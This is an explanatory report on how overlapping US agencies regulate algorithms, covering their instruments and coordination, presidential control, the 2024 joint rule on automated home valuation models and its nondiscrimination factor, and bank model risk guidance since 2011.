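# How Overlapping US Regulators Coordinate on Rules for Algorithms

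## Who regulates algorithms in the United States, and with what instruments

No single agency in the United States regulates algorithms, the computer procedures that turn data into a score, estimate, decision or reply. A bank's credit model, a website's home value estimate and a hospital's chatbot fall under agencies that Congress created to oversee banks, housing, consumer markets or medicine. These agencies rely on statutes that mostly predate the software, and their powers overlap in some places and leave gaps in others.

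Finance has the most regulators. *Who Regulates Whom* (Labonte, 2023) describes a system that Congress built piecemeal, usually after a crisis. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation date from the 1930s, and Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the law that followed the crash of 2007–2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025), jurisdiction in practice depends more on a firm's charter (the legal form under which it operates) than on what the firm does. Two lenders can therefore use identical software on similar customers and have different regulators.

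| Agency | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks |
| Federal Reserve | Bank holding companies, and state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | State-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System |
| National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | Credit unions with a federal charter or federal deposit insurance |
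| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Banks with more than $10 billion in assets and nonbank mortgage lenders of any size, as examiner; consumer lenders generally, as rule-writer |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee mortgages, and the Federal Home Loan Banks |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Most businesses other than banks, for unfair or deceptive practices |
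| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Employers with 15 or more workers, employment agencies and unions |
| Justice Department, Civil Rights Division | Lenders, landlords, public bodies and others that it sues for discrimination |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | Sellers, landlords and lenders under the Fair Housing Act, and lenders whose mortgages it insures |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Telephone, broadcast, cable and satellite companies, and callers who use automated or artificial voices |
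| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Exchanges, brokers, investment advisers, funds and companies that sell securities to the public |
| Agencies of the Department of Health and Human Services | Makers of medical devices, including some software; hospitals and insurers that take federal money; vendors of certified health-record systems |
| State attorneys general | Businesses active in their state, under state law and parts of federal consumer finance law |

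### One set of tools, three lenders

Suppose a national bank with $50 billion in assets, a federal credit union with $1 billion and a nonbank mortgage lender, which makes home loans without taking deposits, all license the same three products. These are a credit score, a chatbot that answers borrowers' questions and an automated valuation model (AVM), which estimates what a home is worth.

| | Home-price model | Credit score | Chatbot |
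|---|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC; CFPB for discrimination | OCC for the bank's soundness; CFPB for treatment of borrowers | OCC; CFPB |
| Federal credit union | NCUA | NCUA | NCUA |
| Nonbank lender | CFPB; FTC; state attorneys general | CFPB; FTC; state regulators | CFPB; FTC; state attorneys general |

HUD and the Justice Department have authority in all three rows, because the ban on discrimination in home lending applies whatever the lender's charter. Other uses of the chatbot involve other agencies. If the bank lets it phone customers in a synthetic voice, the FCC's robocall rules apply. The SEC has an interest if a brokerage uses it to recommend shares, and the EEOC does if the personnel office uses it to sort job applications.

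The overlap in the bank's row is partly a division of labor. An OCC examiner reviewing the credit score checks whether bad predictions could lose the bank money, while the CFPB checks whether the lender treated applicants lawfully. In the nonbank lender's row, the CFPB and the FTC come closer to duplicating each other, since both can enforce the main federal law against lending discrimination.

No federal agency examines the nonbank lender for soundness as the OCC examines the bank, but state regulators, which license such lenders, can. Oversight of the software vendor is even less clear. *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, explains that the CFPB has authority over a software company as a service provider to nonbank lenders and the FTC can bring a case against it, but no uniform framework gives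 state regulators authority over such companies.

A filled cell in the table also means only that an agency has the authority to act. GAO reviewed how five federal agencies oversee home-buying technology, excluding its use by banks. It found that only FHFA had examined the products themselves, at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The CFPB's examinations of mortgage lenders could touch on their software but did not focus on it. The FTC, HUD and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which guarantees some home loans, generally did no product-specific oversight.

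Much of the dispute over credit scores and home-price models is about disparate impact, which is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal and unjustified effects on a protected group, without proof of intent. A lender that tells its staff to refuse applicants of one religion discriminates on purpose, but a lender whose model never records religion may unintentionally produce a similar pattern of refusals if the model gives weight to something that tracks religion closely. Intent is often the hardest thing to prove when an algorithm is involved, so it matters a great deal whether a statute allows claims based on effects. Lawyers and agencies disagree about which statutes do.

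The chatbot raises a different difficulty because it probably runs on a general-purpose model, an AI model that can be put to many uses across sectors, such as the large language models behind most chatbots and agents. The agencies in the first table each regulate a type of firm or a type of conduct. They can deal with the model when it is used in a bank, a clinic or a telephone call, but none of their statutes is about the model itself.

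### What each instrument can compel

A statute binds everyone it covers, including the agencies, and only Congress can change it. Its terms are often general. Labonte notes that statutes typically give financial regulators a goal and leave the specifics to rules.

A rule, in the full sense, is a regulation with the force of law. To make one, an agency normally follows the notice-and-comment procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes the proposed text, invites anyone to comment, considers the comments, and publishes a final version with its reasons. Repealing a rule normally takes the same procedure. A court can strike a rule down if the agency exceeded its statutory authority or reasoned badly.

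Agencies also issue many documents without that procedure, under names such as guidance, bulletin, circular or policy statement. These tell firms how an agency reads the law or what it regards as good practice. Supervisory guidance tells banks what examiners regard as sound practice. None of these documents has the force of law, so a bank does not break the law merely by departing from guidance. But the bank must still satisfy examiners who know the guidance, and who will return the next year, that it is run soundly. Most banks therefore give guidance more weight than the law requires.

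Guidance is also easy to withdraw, which can leave a firm less informed about its duties without changing them. In 2025 FHFA rescinded fair lending guidance for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and waived parts of its fair lending rule. Both companies remained subject to the fair lending statutes, but GAO found that FHFA had not told them how it now expected them to comply. GAO recommended that FHFA give them written direction, and FHFA neither agreed nor disagreed.

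Congress can overturn both agency rules and guidance through a fast procedure created by the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) explains that the procedure covers guidance because the act borrows a broad definition of "rule", which includes any general agency statement "designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy", with a few exceptions. The period for using the procedure starts when an agency submits the document to Congress, but agencies often fail to submit guidance. Members of Congress therefore ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for an opinion that the document counts as a rule, and that opinion takes the place of the submission.

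By October 2024 Congress had used the Congressional Review Act to overturn 20 agency actions. One was a guidance document, a 2013 CFPB bulletin on discrimination in car loans arranged through dealers, which Congress struck down in 2018. The act treats an overturned action as though it had never taken effect, and the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form unless a later statute allows it.

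In an interagency statement, several agencies jointly declare how they interpret existing laws or will enforce them. It is among the least binding instruments and creates no new duty, but firms learn from it where the agencies may focus next.

Regulators also have two instruments that apply the law to one firm at a time, examinations and enforcement orders. An examination is a regular, confidential inspection of a bank, credit union or other supervised firm. It lets the regulator see a model's documentation, test results and complaints before any harm becomes public, and examiners can tell the firm to change what it is doing. Not every agency has this power. The FTC, for instance, investigates particular companies but has no examiners who make regular visits. An enforcement order is stronger than an examination. Labonte lists fines, cease-and-desist orders, lawsuits and the loss of a license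 among the sanctions available to financial regulators. An order binds only the firm it names, though competitors with the same software tend to read it closely.

### How agencies coordinate

Authority in American government is normally split among agencies. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites a count by Farhang and Yaver, which found that the average law delegates power to almost three executive agencies. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012), the standard account of how agencies manage this overlap, sorts their methods into consultation, interagency agreements, joint policymaking and presidential management.

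Consultation means that one agency decides but may, or must, hear from another first. How much this constrains the deciding agency varies widely. Under the federal pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies about an application, which adds little to what it could do anyway. When the EPA writes pesticide regulations, it must ask the Secretary of Agriculture for comments and publish its response. The Interior Department cannot issue certain rules on coal-mining waste unless the EPA agrees, which effectively gives the EPA a veto.

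Agencies usually make agreements through memoranda of understanding, short documents that divide up work or promise to share information. Courts generally will not enforce them. Freeman and Rossi give the example of permits for power lines across federal land. Congress, frustrated by delays, told the Energy Department in 2005 to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed a memorandum in 2006, but applicants still had to go through one agency after another. In 2009 the nine had to negotiate a second agreement, with new lead agencies and firm timelines.

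Joint policymaking ranges from shared guidelines to joint rules. In a joint rule, several agencies write and adopt one binding regulation, and each enters it in its own part of the federal code. (Freeman and Rossi call this version a "common" rule.) Agencies can instead use parallel rulemaking, issuing separate rules on the same kind of system, each under its own statute. Joint rules were rare in 2010, when Freeman and Rossi counted 139 among 3,572 federal rules, or 3.9%. That year's financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required a number of new ones, including the six-agency rule on automated home valuations.

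Their main example is car regulation. In 2009 carmakers faced fuel economy standards from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the prospect of greenhouse gas standards from EPA, and a third set from California. The two federal agencies wrote a joint rule, although their statutes differed. NHTSA could let manufacturers pay fines instead of complying, as some European makers of expensive cars had long done, but EPA could not. The agencies resolved this by giving small-volume manufacturers a temporary alternative standard. They also agreed on common test procedures and a single set of reports. Neither agency gained new powers, and their joint technical teams often met daily to do the work.

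Presidential management covers everything the White House does to make agencies act consistently, from special advisers to the review of draft rules. Its main instrument is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Under a 1993 order, OIRA checks executive departments' significant rules, including those that cost or save the economy $100 million or more a year, and circulates them to other agencies for comment. Freeman and Rossi were unsure whether OIRA put much effort into consistency between agencies, as opposed to costs and benefits.

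The best argument for overlapping regulators is that if one agency misses a danger or declines to act on it, another may step in. Agencies also bring different expertise, and several regulators are harder for a lobby to capture than one. But overlap duplicates work, makes firms spend money to satisfy inconsistent demands, and leaves gaps when each agency assumes another is responsible. It also lets members of Congress take credit for decisions their constituents like and blame agencies they do not oversee for the rest.

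Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies is the remedy, because Congress rarely agrees to mergers and a merger may only move the dispute inside one agency. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed parts of more than forty agencies after 2001, and its components kept fighting over drug and immigration cases. Biber (2012), replying to the article, regards the choice between lumping decisions together and splitting them as a permanent one. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against treating overlap and coordination as the same question, since two agencies can have identical powers over a bank and never speak, or have separate powers and work closely together.

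### Independence and presidential control

An independent agency is one whose leaders Congress has shielded to some degree from the President. A board or commission whose members serve fixed terms usually runs the agency. Under many of the statutes, the President could remove members only for cause, typically "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The FTC, SEC, FCC, EEOC, FDIC, NCUA and Federal Reserve all have boards or commissions. HUD, the Justice Department and the health department are ordinary parts of the executive branch. The CFPB and FHFA each have a single director, whom the President has been able to dismiss at will since Supreme Court rulings in 2020 and 2021.

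When Freeman and Rossi wrote, independent agencies sent the White House an annual plan but did not submit their rules to OIRA for review. President Trump ended that exemption on February 18, 2025 with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). Independent agencies must now send OIRA every significant rule, proposed or final, before publication. The White House budget office may, within the law, adjust their funds to bar spending on particular activities. Each agency must appoint a White House liaison. The order also binds every executive branch employee to the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law, including in regulations, guidance and positions in court.

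The Supreme Court went further on June 29, 2026. In Trump v. Slaughter, a case about an FTC commissioner whom the President had dismissed, it held 6–3 that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from removal at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution vests executive power in one President and that the FTC exercises this power when it writes regulations, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court, so the President must be able to remove its commissioners. The decision overruled Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 precedent that had supported the independence of such commissions.

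The ruling itself covers only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections and powers. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the President can now probably remove their members at will. The three dissenting justices, led by Justice Sotomayor, argued that the historical record was far less clear than the majority claimed. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, observed that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known they would lose their independence.

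The change should make it easier for overlapping regulators to act jointly, since one office reviews all the drafts and one legal reading prevails among the agencies. For the same reason, it somewhat weakens the argument that overlap provides insurance. If the FTC and the CFPB both have power over a lender's credit score, the second agency is a backstop only if it can act when the first will not. The President can now remove the leaders of both agencies, but not state attorneys general.

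The Federal Reserve keeps some of its independence. In Trump v. Cook, decided the same day as Slaughter, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's distinct history. The Slaughter dissenters found this exception hard to reconcile with the majority's reasoning. Executive Order 14215 exempts the Federal Reserve only in its conduct of monetary policy, so its supervision and regulation of banks, through which it oversees their use of algorithms, remain subject to White House review.

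## The automated home valuation rule

Six of the agencies that oversee mortgage lending have jointly written a binding rule on automated valuation models (AVMs), algorithms that estimate what a home is worth. Lenders and investors use these estimates to judge whether selling a house would repay the loan. The models use the property's past sales, recent sales of similar homes, and features of the house and its location. GAO says a human appraisal usually costs $350 to $600 and can take more than a week. An AVM produces an estimate in seconds at little cost to the buyer. However, one company estimated that models cannot value about 15% of American homes because they are too unusual or remote to have enough data.

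A lender can end up with a loan larger than the house is worth if the estimate is too high, and an owner can lose the loan or a better interest rate if it is too low. The valuation rule deals with both problems. Bank examiners have mostly worried about high estimates, while enforcers of the fair lending laws have mostly worried about low ones in particular neighborhoods.

### Fourteen years from mandate to rule

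Congress ordered the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which added section 1125 to the appraisal reform law of 1989. The codified text, *Automated valuation models used to estimate collateral value for mortgage lending purposes* in the U.S. Code, calls for quality control standards that give lenders good reason to trust the models' estimates, guard against manipulated data, try to prevent conflicts of interest, and provide for tests and reviews of random samples. It also lets six agencies (the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the NCUA, the CFPB and FHFA) account for "any other such factor" that they determine to be appropriate.

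The agencies released a proposal on June 1, 2023 and received about 50 comments from lenders, appraisers, model developers and advocacy groups. They kept the text largely as proposed, adopted it one agency at a time in June and July 2024, and issued it jointly on July 17, according to regreport.info's *Agencies jointly issue final automated valuation rule setting quality control standards* (2024). The official text and the agencies' reasons appeared in the Federal Register on August 7 as *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). One commenter asked for 18 months to prepare, and another asked for at least 24 for credit unions. The agencies chose the start of the first calendar quarter after 12 months, so the rule took effect on October 1, 2025.

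The agencies' own history of the rule doesn't explain the gap between the 2010 mandate and the 2023 proposal. Part of the reason is probably that the bank and credit union regulators felt little urgency. They had already given the lenders they examined nonbinding guidance on AVMs in December 2010, and few of those lenders used AVMs for the decisions the rule covers. Even in 2024, FDIC staff estimated that no more than about 10% of the banks the FDIC supervises did so.

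The FDIC also searched nearly 22,000 of its examination reports from June 2011 to June 2021 and found only 44 that flagged a bank's use or management of AVMs as needing improvement. It inferred from the other 99.8% that the banks had satisfactory practices or did not use AVMs. That inference is generous, because if about one bank in ten used an AVM, the 44 reports are roughly 2% of those that could have raised a problem, and some reports may not mention AVMs only because the examiner did not look at them.

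By 2022, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had both built machine learning into their valuation models, and the Biden administration had set up a task force on racial bias in home appraisals, known as PAVE. According to the Appraisal Institute's *Agencies Release Proposed Rule on Quality Control Standards for AVMs*, the rule was part of the task force's 2022 action plan and the last proposal to appear under Dodd-Frank's mandates. The CFPB, which must consult small businesses before it proposes a rule likely to burden many of them, published the results of that consultation in May 2022. Concern about discrimination probably revived the mandate, which would also explain why the agencies used their power to add a factor.

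The six versions match in substance but not word for word, because each agency added its own to its part of the federal code. The CFPB put its version in Regulation Z, which mainly implements the Truth in Lending Act, so it could refer to definitions already there that the other agencies had to write out. Five of the six agencies also separately estimated the cost to small institutions, and their estimates differ widely.

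| Agency | Hours per small institution | Assumed cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | 180 | $128 |
| Federal Reserve | 160 | $117 |
| FDIC | 120 in the first year, then 40 | $100, then $92 |
| NCUA | At most 33 a year | $33 |

The CFPB estimated 194 hours in the first year. The agencies' estimates differ partly because the NCUA used the average pay of all staff at small credit unions, while the FDIC assumed a mix of analysts, compliance officers, lawyers and managers. The FDIC acknowledged that it lacked information on the hours its banks would need. One commenter expected a rigorous statistical approach to take 100 to 400 hours a year.

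### Whom and what the rule covers

The rule applies to mortgage originators and secondary market issuers. An originator is anyone who, for pay, takes a mortgage application, helps a consumer apply, or offers or negotiates terms. This includes banks, credit unions and nonbank lenders, but generally not companies that only collect payments on existing loans. A secondary market issuer is any party that creates, structures or organizes a sale of mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds paid from a pool of home loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the best-known issuers, but the definition also covers private firms.

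The rule covers only homes that have one to four units and are the borrower's principal dwelling, so it excludes vacation homes. The borrower does not have to own the land, so a manufactured home on a rented lot can qualify. The rule applies whatever the loan is for, including when a shopkeeper borrows against her house to buy inventory.

Lenders must work out for themselves whether a given tool is an automated valuation model. Under the agencies' test, a tool qualifies if it is computerized, is a model, and is meant to estimate the value of a principal dwelling that secures a mortgage. When commenters asked whether the price guides that lenders use for manufactured homes would count, the agencies declined to give an opinion on any specific product.

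A tool that meets the test comes under the rule only when a firm uses it for a credit decision or a covered securitization determination. A credit decision is about whether and on what terms to originate, modify, terminate or otherwise change a mortgage, including a change to the limit on a line of credit. A covered securitization determination is either a decision to waive an appraisal for a loan that an issuer may buy, or the work of structuring, disclosing and marketing a new mortgage-backed security.

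Three uses fall outside the rule:

- a licensed or certified appraiser's use of an AVM while preparing an appraisal
- a lender's monitoring of the loans it already holds
- a review of a valuation that someone has already completed

The agencies based these limits on the statute's definition of an AVM as a model that originators and issuers use "to determine the collateral worth" of a mortgage. In their reading, monitoring and reviewing check a value rather than determine it. Appraisers must reach a conclusion they can support without the model. The rule also does not cover price estimates on real estate websites, since nobody uses them to make credit decisions.

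### One refinancing

Suppose a homeowner asks a national bank to refinance her $240,000 mortgage, and the bank's licensed model values her house at $400,000. For some loans, bank regulators accept an evaluation, which is simpler than an appraisal and does not need a licensed appraiser. If the bank uses the model's value in an evaluation for her loan, it is making a credit decision and must have quality controls for the model.

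If the bank instead plans to sell the loan to Fannie Mae, it submits her application with an estimated value of $400,000. Fannie Mae's system, which may use its own AVM, determines whether that value is acceptable. If it is, Fannie Mae can offer to waive the appraisal. Fannie Mae has then made the covered decision and is responsible for the model. The bank has no duty to check the model, although the loan depends on the result. Many commenters had argued for this arrangement because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac treat their data and testing as proprietary, so lenders cannot check their models.

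If Fannie Mae does not offer a waiver, the bank hires an appraiser, who may use an AVM as a starting point. The rule does not cover that use. It also does not apply when the bank runs its own model to check the appraiser's figure or revalues all its mortgages a year later. It does apply if the owner has opened a line of credit on the house and the bank cuts the limit because the model shows that prices have fallen.

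Some commenters objected that the rule should not cover the same software on the same house for some uses but not others. They wanted it to cover AVMs that lenders use to review appraisals, partly so that lenders would catch discriminatory valuations. The agencies' reading of "determine" is reasonable, but it is weakest for reviews, because a bank that throws out an appraisal when its model produces a different value has let the model affect the loan.

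### What a random sample test might compute

A firm that makes covered decisions must adopt and maintain "policies, practices, procedures, and control systems" to ensure that its AVMs meet the quality control standards. A lender might, for example, bar commissioned loan officers from choosing among several models' estimates, or log changes to a home's recorded floor area. The rule requires neither measure and leaves each institution to design controls that suit its size, complexity and risk.

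The FDIC gives back-testing, or comparing past estimates with later sale prices, as an example of what the accuracy standards may involve. In a hypothetical test, a lender randomly selects ten homes that its model valued shortly before they sold, five in a newer subdivision and five in an older neighborhood. For each home, the lender subtracts the sale price from the estimate and divides the result by the sale price. A home valued at $235,000 that sold for $250,000 has an error of −6%.

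| Homes | Errors, % of price | Median error | Median size of error | Within 10% of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer subdivision | +2, −2, +3, −3, +1 | +1% | 2% | 5 of 5 |
| Older neighborhood | −12, −6, +13, −9, −4 | −6% | 9% | 3 of 5 |
| All ten | As above | −2.5% | 3.5% | 8 of 10 |

The median error shows whether the model tends to overestimate or underestimate. The median size of the errors, ignoring plus and minus signs, shows how far off a typical estimate is. A real test would need far more than ten homes, and many small lenders do not make enough loans to provide that many.

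The rule sets no threshold, sample size, schedule or statistic, so whether this model passes depends on the lender's policy. The model passes if the policy requires 75% of all estimates to fall within 10% of the price. It fails if the policy requires 90%, or if the lender applies the 75% standard to each neighborhood separately.

Most commenters liked this flexibility, but one thought community banks might prefer clear and simple instructions, and another wanted the agencies to turn their 2010 guidelines into binding rules. The agencies replied that detailed rules would become unmanageable as the technology changed, and that guidance is easier to update. They pointed lenders to existing guidance, including the bank regulators' model risk guidance on validating models.

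Sale prices are also an imperfect measure of a model's accuracy. A 2022 study by Fu, Jin and Liu, which GAO reviewed, found that higher estimates on the real estate website Zillow led to higher listing prices and generally to higher sale prices in several cities. Where buyers and sellers can see an estimate, testing it against the sale price will therefore make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is.

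### Error by neighborhood

The pattern in the invented sample also appears in real data. Another GAO-reviewed study of Zillow's estimates, by Fu, Huang and colleagues, found them less accurate in poor neighborhoods than in rich ones. It also found that poor neighborhoods gained more from the estimates despite the larger errors, because buyers and sellers there were less certain about prices to begin with.

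These results come from a public website, and lenders' models may do better or worse. Outsiders have trouble checking this because vendors often do not disclose the data they use and, according to a 2023 study by Brown and Engler, may report accuracy statistics selectively.

The models are an alternative to appraisers, who also make errors. In 2019, academic and Fannie Mae researchers studied 6.5 million home-purchase appraisals and found that, for 69% of the properties, appraisers had adjusted the weight they gave to comparable sales in a way that raised the appraisal to the contract price. Brown and Engler's review of earlier work found evidence of a high degree of racial bias in traditional appraisals. The models do not take the owner's race into account, and in industry-sponsored tests they estimated values more reliably than appraisers did.

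Other researchers, including Neal, Perry and Zhu in 2024, object that models learn from past prices, which past discrimination has pushed down in some places. A back-test cannot detect this. Suppose homes in a mostly Black neighborhood sell for 15% less than similar homes elsewhere because of that history. A model that predicts those prices exactly has zero error on the test, but it carries the discount into each new loan. To find the problem, a lender has to compare similar homes across neighborhoods and then decide how much of the gap reflects real differences in location.

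### The nondiscrimination factor

Congress listed four factors, none of which concerns discrimination. The agencies added a fifth, which requires quality control standards designed to "comply with applicable nondiscrimination laws". They relied on the "any other such factor" clause, which is an express delegation, meaning that it explicitly gives agencies the power to fill in a standard.

The delegation is broad, but the word "such" arguably limits it to factors like the four in the list, which concern the accuracy and integrity of estimates. The Office of Advocacy, an independent office within the Small Business Administration, pointed out that the statute does not mention discrimination and asked the agencies to drop the nondiscrimination factor.

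The agencies tied the nondiscrimination factor to the quality control factors already listed in the statute. They reasoned that a biased estimate deserves less confidence, that discriminatory assumptions in a model may amount to data manipulation, and that fair lending reviews are a kind of testing. The wording of clauses that let agencies add factors has mattered more since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

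Commenters who opposed the factor also called it redundant, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act already cover home valuations. The agencies agreed that those laws apply but said the factor creates an independent requirement. I think this requirement does add something to the existing laws.

Unlike the discrimination statutes, which forbid an outcome, the valuation rule requires a process. A lender that has never considered whether its model discriminates can therefore break the rule even if the model is fair.

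The complaint that the factor is vague is stronger. The agencies prescribed no test for bias and issued no new guidance, saying that existing guidance already dealt with many of the elements. But the FDIC acknowledged in its cost analysis that it had never issued guidance or regulations directly addressing nondiscrimination laws in AVM policies and controls. Small lenders told the CFPB in 2022 that they did not know how to assess fair lending problems in an AVM, and the final rule contains no instructions for doing so.

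Banks also raised concerns about lawsuits, because the CFPB's version is in Regulation Z and borrowers can sue over some violations of the Truth in Lending Act. The CFPB answered that its authority for the rule comes from the appraisal reform law, not the Truth in Lending Act.

The factor refers to other laws, so its requirements depend on how those laws are interpreted. If a court or agency decides that a lending statute covers only intentional discrimination, a lender's controls no longer have to test for unequal effects under that statute, even though the valuation rule hasn't changed. Federal agencies narrowed their use of disparate impact in 2025 and 2026, which in practice narrowed what the factor requires. But "applicable nondiscrimination laws" is not limited to federal statutes, so a state attorney general could argue that it includes a stricter state law.

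The agencies had already run into trouble with a cross-reference while writing the rule. Their proposal defined "mortgage originator" by pointing to the Truth in Lending Act, whose definition covers only consumer loans. That would have left out firms that make only business loans secured by homes, which the agencies meant to cover. After a commenter pointed out the mismatch, the agencies copied the definition into the rule and changed the wording, so its meaning stays the same until they amend it.

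### Who enforces the rule

Section 1125 divides enforcement by type of firm, as Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) sets out. The primary federal regulator of a bank or credit union enforces the rule against that institution and any subsidiary it owns and controls. The FTC, the CFPB and state attorneys general enforce it against other market participants. FHFA enforces it against Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under its own statute.

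If the national bank in the refinancing example has more than $10 billion in assets, the OCC enforces the valuation rule and the CFPB enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. One biased model could then lead to two cases, one by the OCC over missing controls and one by the CFPB over the treatment of borrowers. At a smaller national bank, the OCC enforces both. A nonbank lender with the same model answers to the CFPB, the FTC and its state's attorney general, although the FTC had no part in writing the rule. Section 1125 does not name the state regulators that license and examine nonbank lenders.

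The rule does not cover model vendors, because the statute covers only originators and issuers. Several commenters objected that vendors know how the models work and lenders do not. The Office of Advocacy added that small lenders lack the bargaining power to make vendors cooperate. The agencies replied that lenders should be able to work with vendors as they do to comply with other rules, and that a lender remains responsible for what its vendors do. A lender should not rely solely on a vendor's claims about its testing, but it need not repeat the tests if it has a sound way of judging them.

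Commenters also asked for an exemption for small lenders, a safe harbor, or a certificate from an independent tester that would satisfy the rule. The agencies noted that section 1125 contains no exemptions or safe harbors. They said lenders could use outside testers but would still have to meet the rule's obligations themselves.

Some evidence suggests that pressure reaches vendors through their customers. One company told GAO that it had hired outside help to comply with the rule, and another said it tested its model for valuation bias every month. An industry standards body set up a working group on AVMs, partly to help companies comply. GAO also heard that smaller lenders may rely on vendors to do the testing.

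GAO described who examined these tools before the rule took effect, but its account leaves out banks. Each year, FHFA conducted three to five targeted examinations of models, including AVMs, at each of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Its officials expected to use the rule as a standard in these examinations. State regulators examined nonbank lenders but did not evaluate specific tools.

As of May 2025 the FTC had taken no public enforcement action involving the products GAO studied, and the CFPB had taken none as of December 2024. HUD's fair housing office had opened few investigations. Its officials explained that borrowers often do not know a model was involved, and that companies are reluctant to hand over proprietary information.

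Nonbank lenders make most American home loans but receive the least oversight. That oversight may have weakened further since April 2025, when the CFPB announced in a memorandum on priorities that it would supervise nonbanks less relative to banks and shift work to the states. The memorandum also limited fair lending enforcement on race to intentional discrimination with identified victims.

### The rule since 2025

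On February 12, 2025, before the rule took effect, Representative Clyde introduced resolutions in the House under the Congressional Review Act to cancel it. A joint rule is legally a separate rule for each agency, so he needed a separate resolution for each version: *H.J. Res. 47* (2025) for the OCC's, *H.J. Res. 48* (2025) for the Federal Reserve's and *H.J. Res. 49* (2025) for the FDIC's. If Congress had passed only these three, the rule would still have covered credit unions and nonbank lenders but not banks. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists no action on the FDIC resolution after it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced.

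FHFA's web page for the rule, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), lists it as final and effective October 1, 2025. None of the six agencies appears to have proposed amending the rule or announced that it will stop enforcing it. FHFA has changed how it checks for discrimination, though. It conducted five examinations devoted to fair lending between 2019 and 2024, but in April 2025 its officials told GAO that they would instead consider fair lending risk, as appropriate, within examinations of financial soundness. In July 2025 FHFA proposed repealing its separate fair lending rule for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If that rule is repealed, the valuation rule's nondiscrimination factor would still apply to both companies.

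## Model risk guidance for banks, 2011 to 2026

When lenders asked for detailed instructions on testing home valuation models, regulators referred them to older guidance. Bank regulators had applied that guidance since 2011 to models of every kind, including credit scores, trading models and loss forecasts. It covers model risk, the chance of loss or bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Although Congress never told the regulators to write the guidance and it has never had the force of law, for 15 years it was the closest thing American banking had to a general standard for algorithms.

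### The power over unsafe and unsound practices

Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets regulators act against a bank that engages in an "unsafe or unsound practice". The regulator can order the bank to stop and can fine it, and the FDIC can end its deposit insurance. The act does not define the phrase. Some courts have relied on a description that John Horne, then chairman of the board that regulated savings and loan associations, gave Congress in 1966 (OCC and FDIC, Federal Register, 2026). Horne described conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that, if it continued, could bring abnormal risk, loss or damage to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds.

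Section 8 does not mention models, but a bank that approves thousands of loans with a model nobody has checked could fit Horne's description. Examiners therefore do not need a law about models to object to a badly run one. They and the bank still need a shared understanding of prudent model use, which guidance provides. Binding rules covered only a few models. Capital rules required certain large banks to validate the models used to calculate their capital requirements, and the home valuation rule did not take effect until 2025.

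The OCC issued guidance on credit scoring in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. On April 4, 2011, it and the Federal Reserve issued a broader document, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), on how banks should develop, test, use and oversee models. The Federal Reserve sent it out with a letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), numbered SR 11-7, and bankers came to call the guidance by that number. The OCC issued the guidance as Bulletin 2011-12.

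The FDIC did not adopt the 2011 model risk guidance until June 2017, so for six years it did not cover state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System. The NCUA never adopted it, and it does not apply to credit unions, as the lawyers Santangelo, Goldstein and colleagues pointed out to clients.

### What counted as a model, and who checked it

The Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A model had three parts, which took in data and assumptions, did the calculation and reported the result in a usable form. The inputs could be an expert's opinions, as long as the output was a number.

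Banks had trouble applying this definition to software used to detect money laundering. The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC responded to their questions in April 2021 with the *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems*. The agencies acknowledged that no statute or regulation defines a model for this purpose. They wrote that a simple tool that flags every wire transfer above a set amount is probably not a model, and neither is a system that adds up cash transactions across branches for mandatory reports. They left other cases to each bank, but expected banks to run the software soundly whether or not they classified it as a model.

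The three regulators also accepted that some of the usual tests might not suit these systems. A bank often does not learn what became of the activity it reported as suspicious, so it cannot easily check whether the software's alerts were correct. It may also reasonably tolerate more false alarms to catch more crime.

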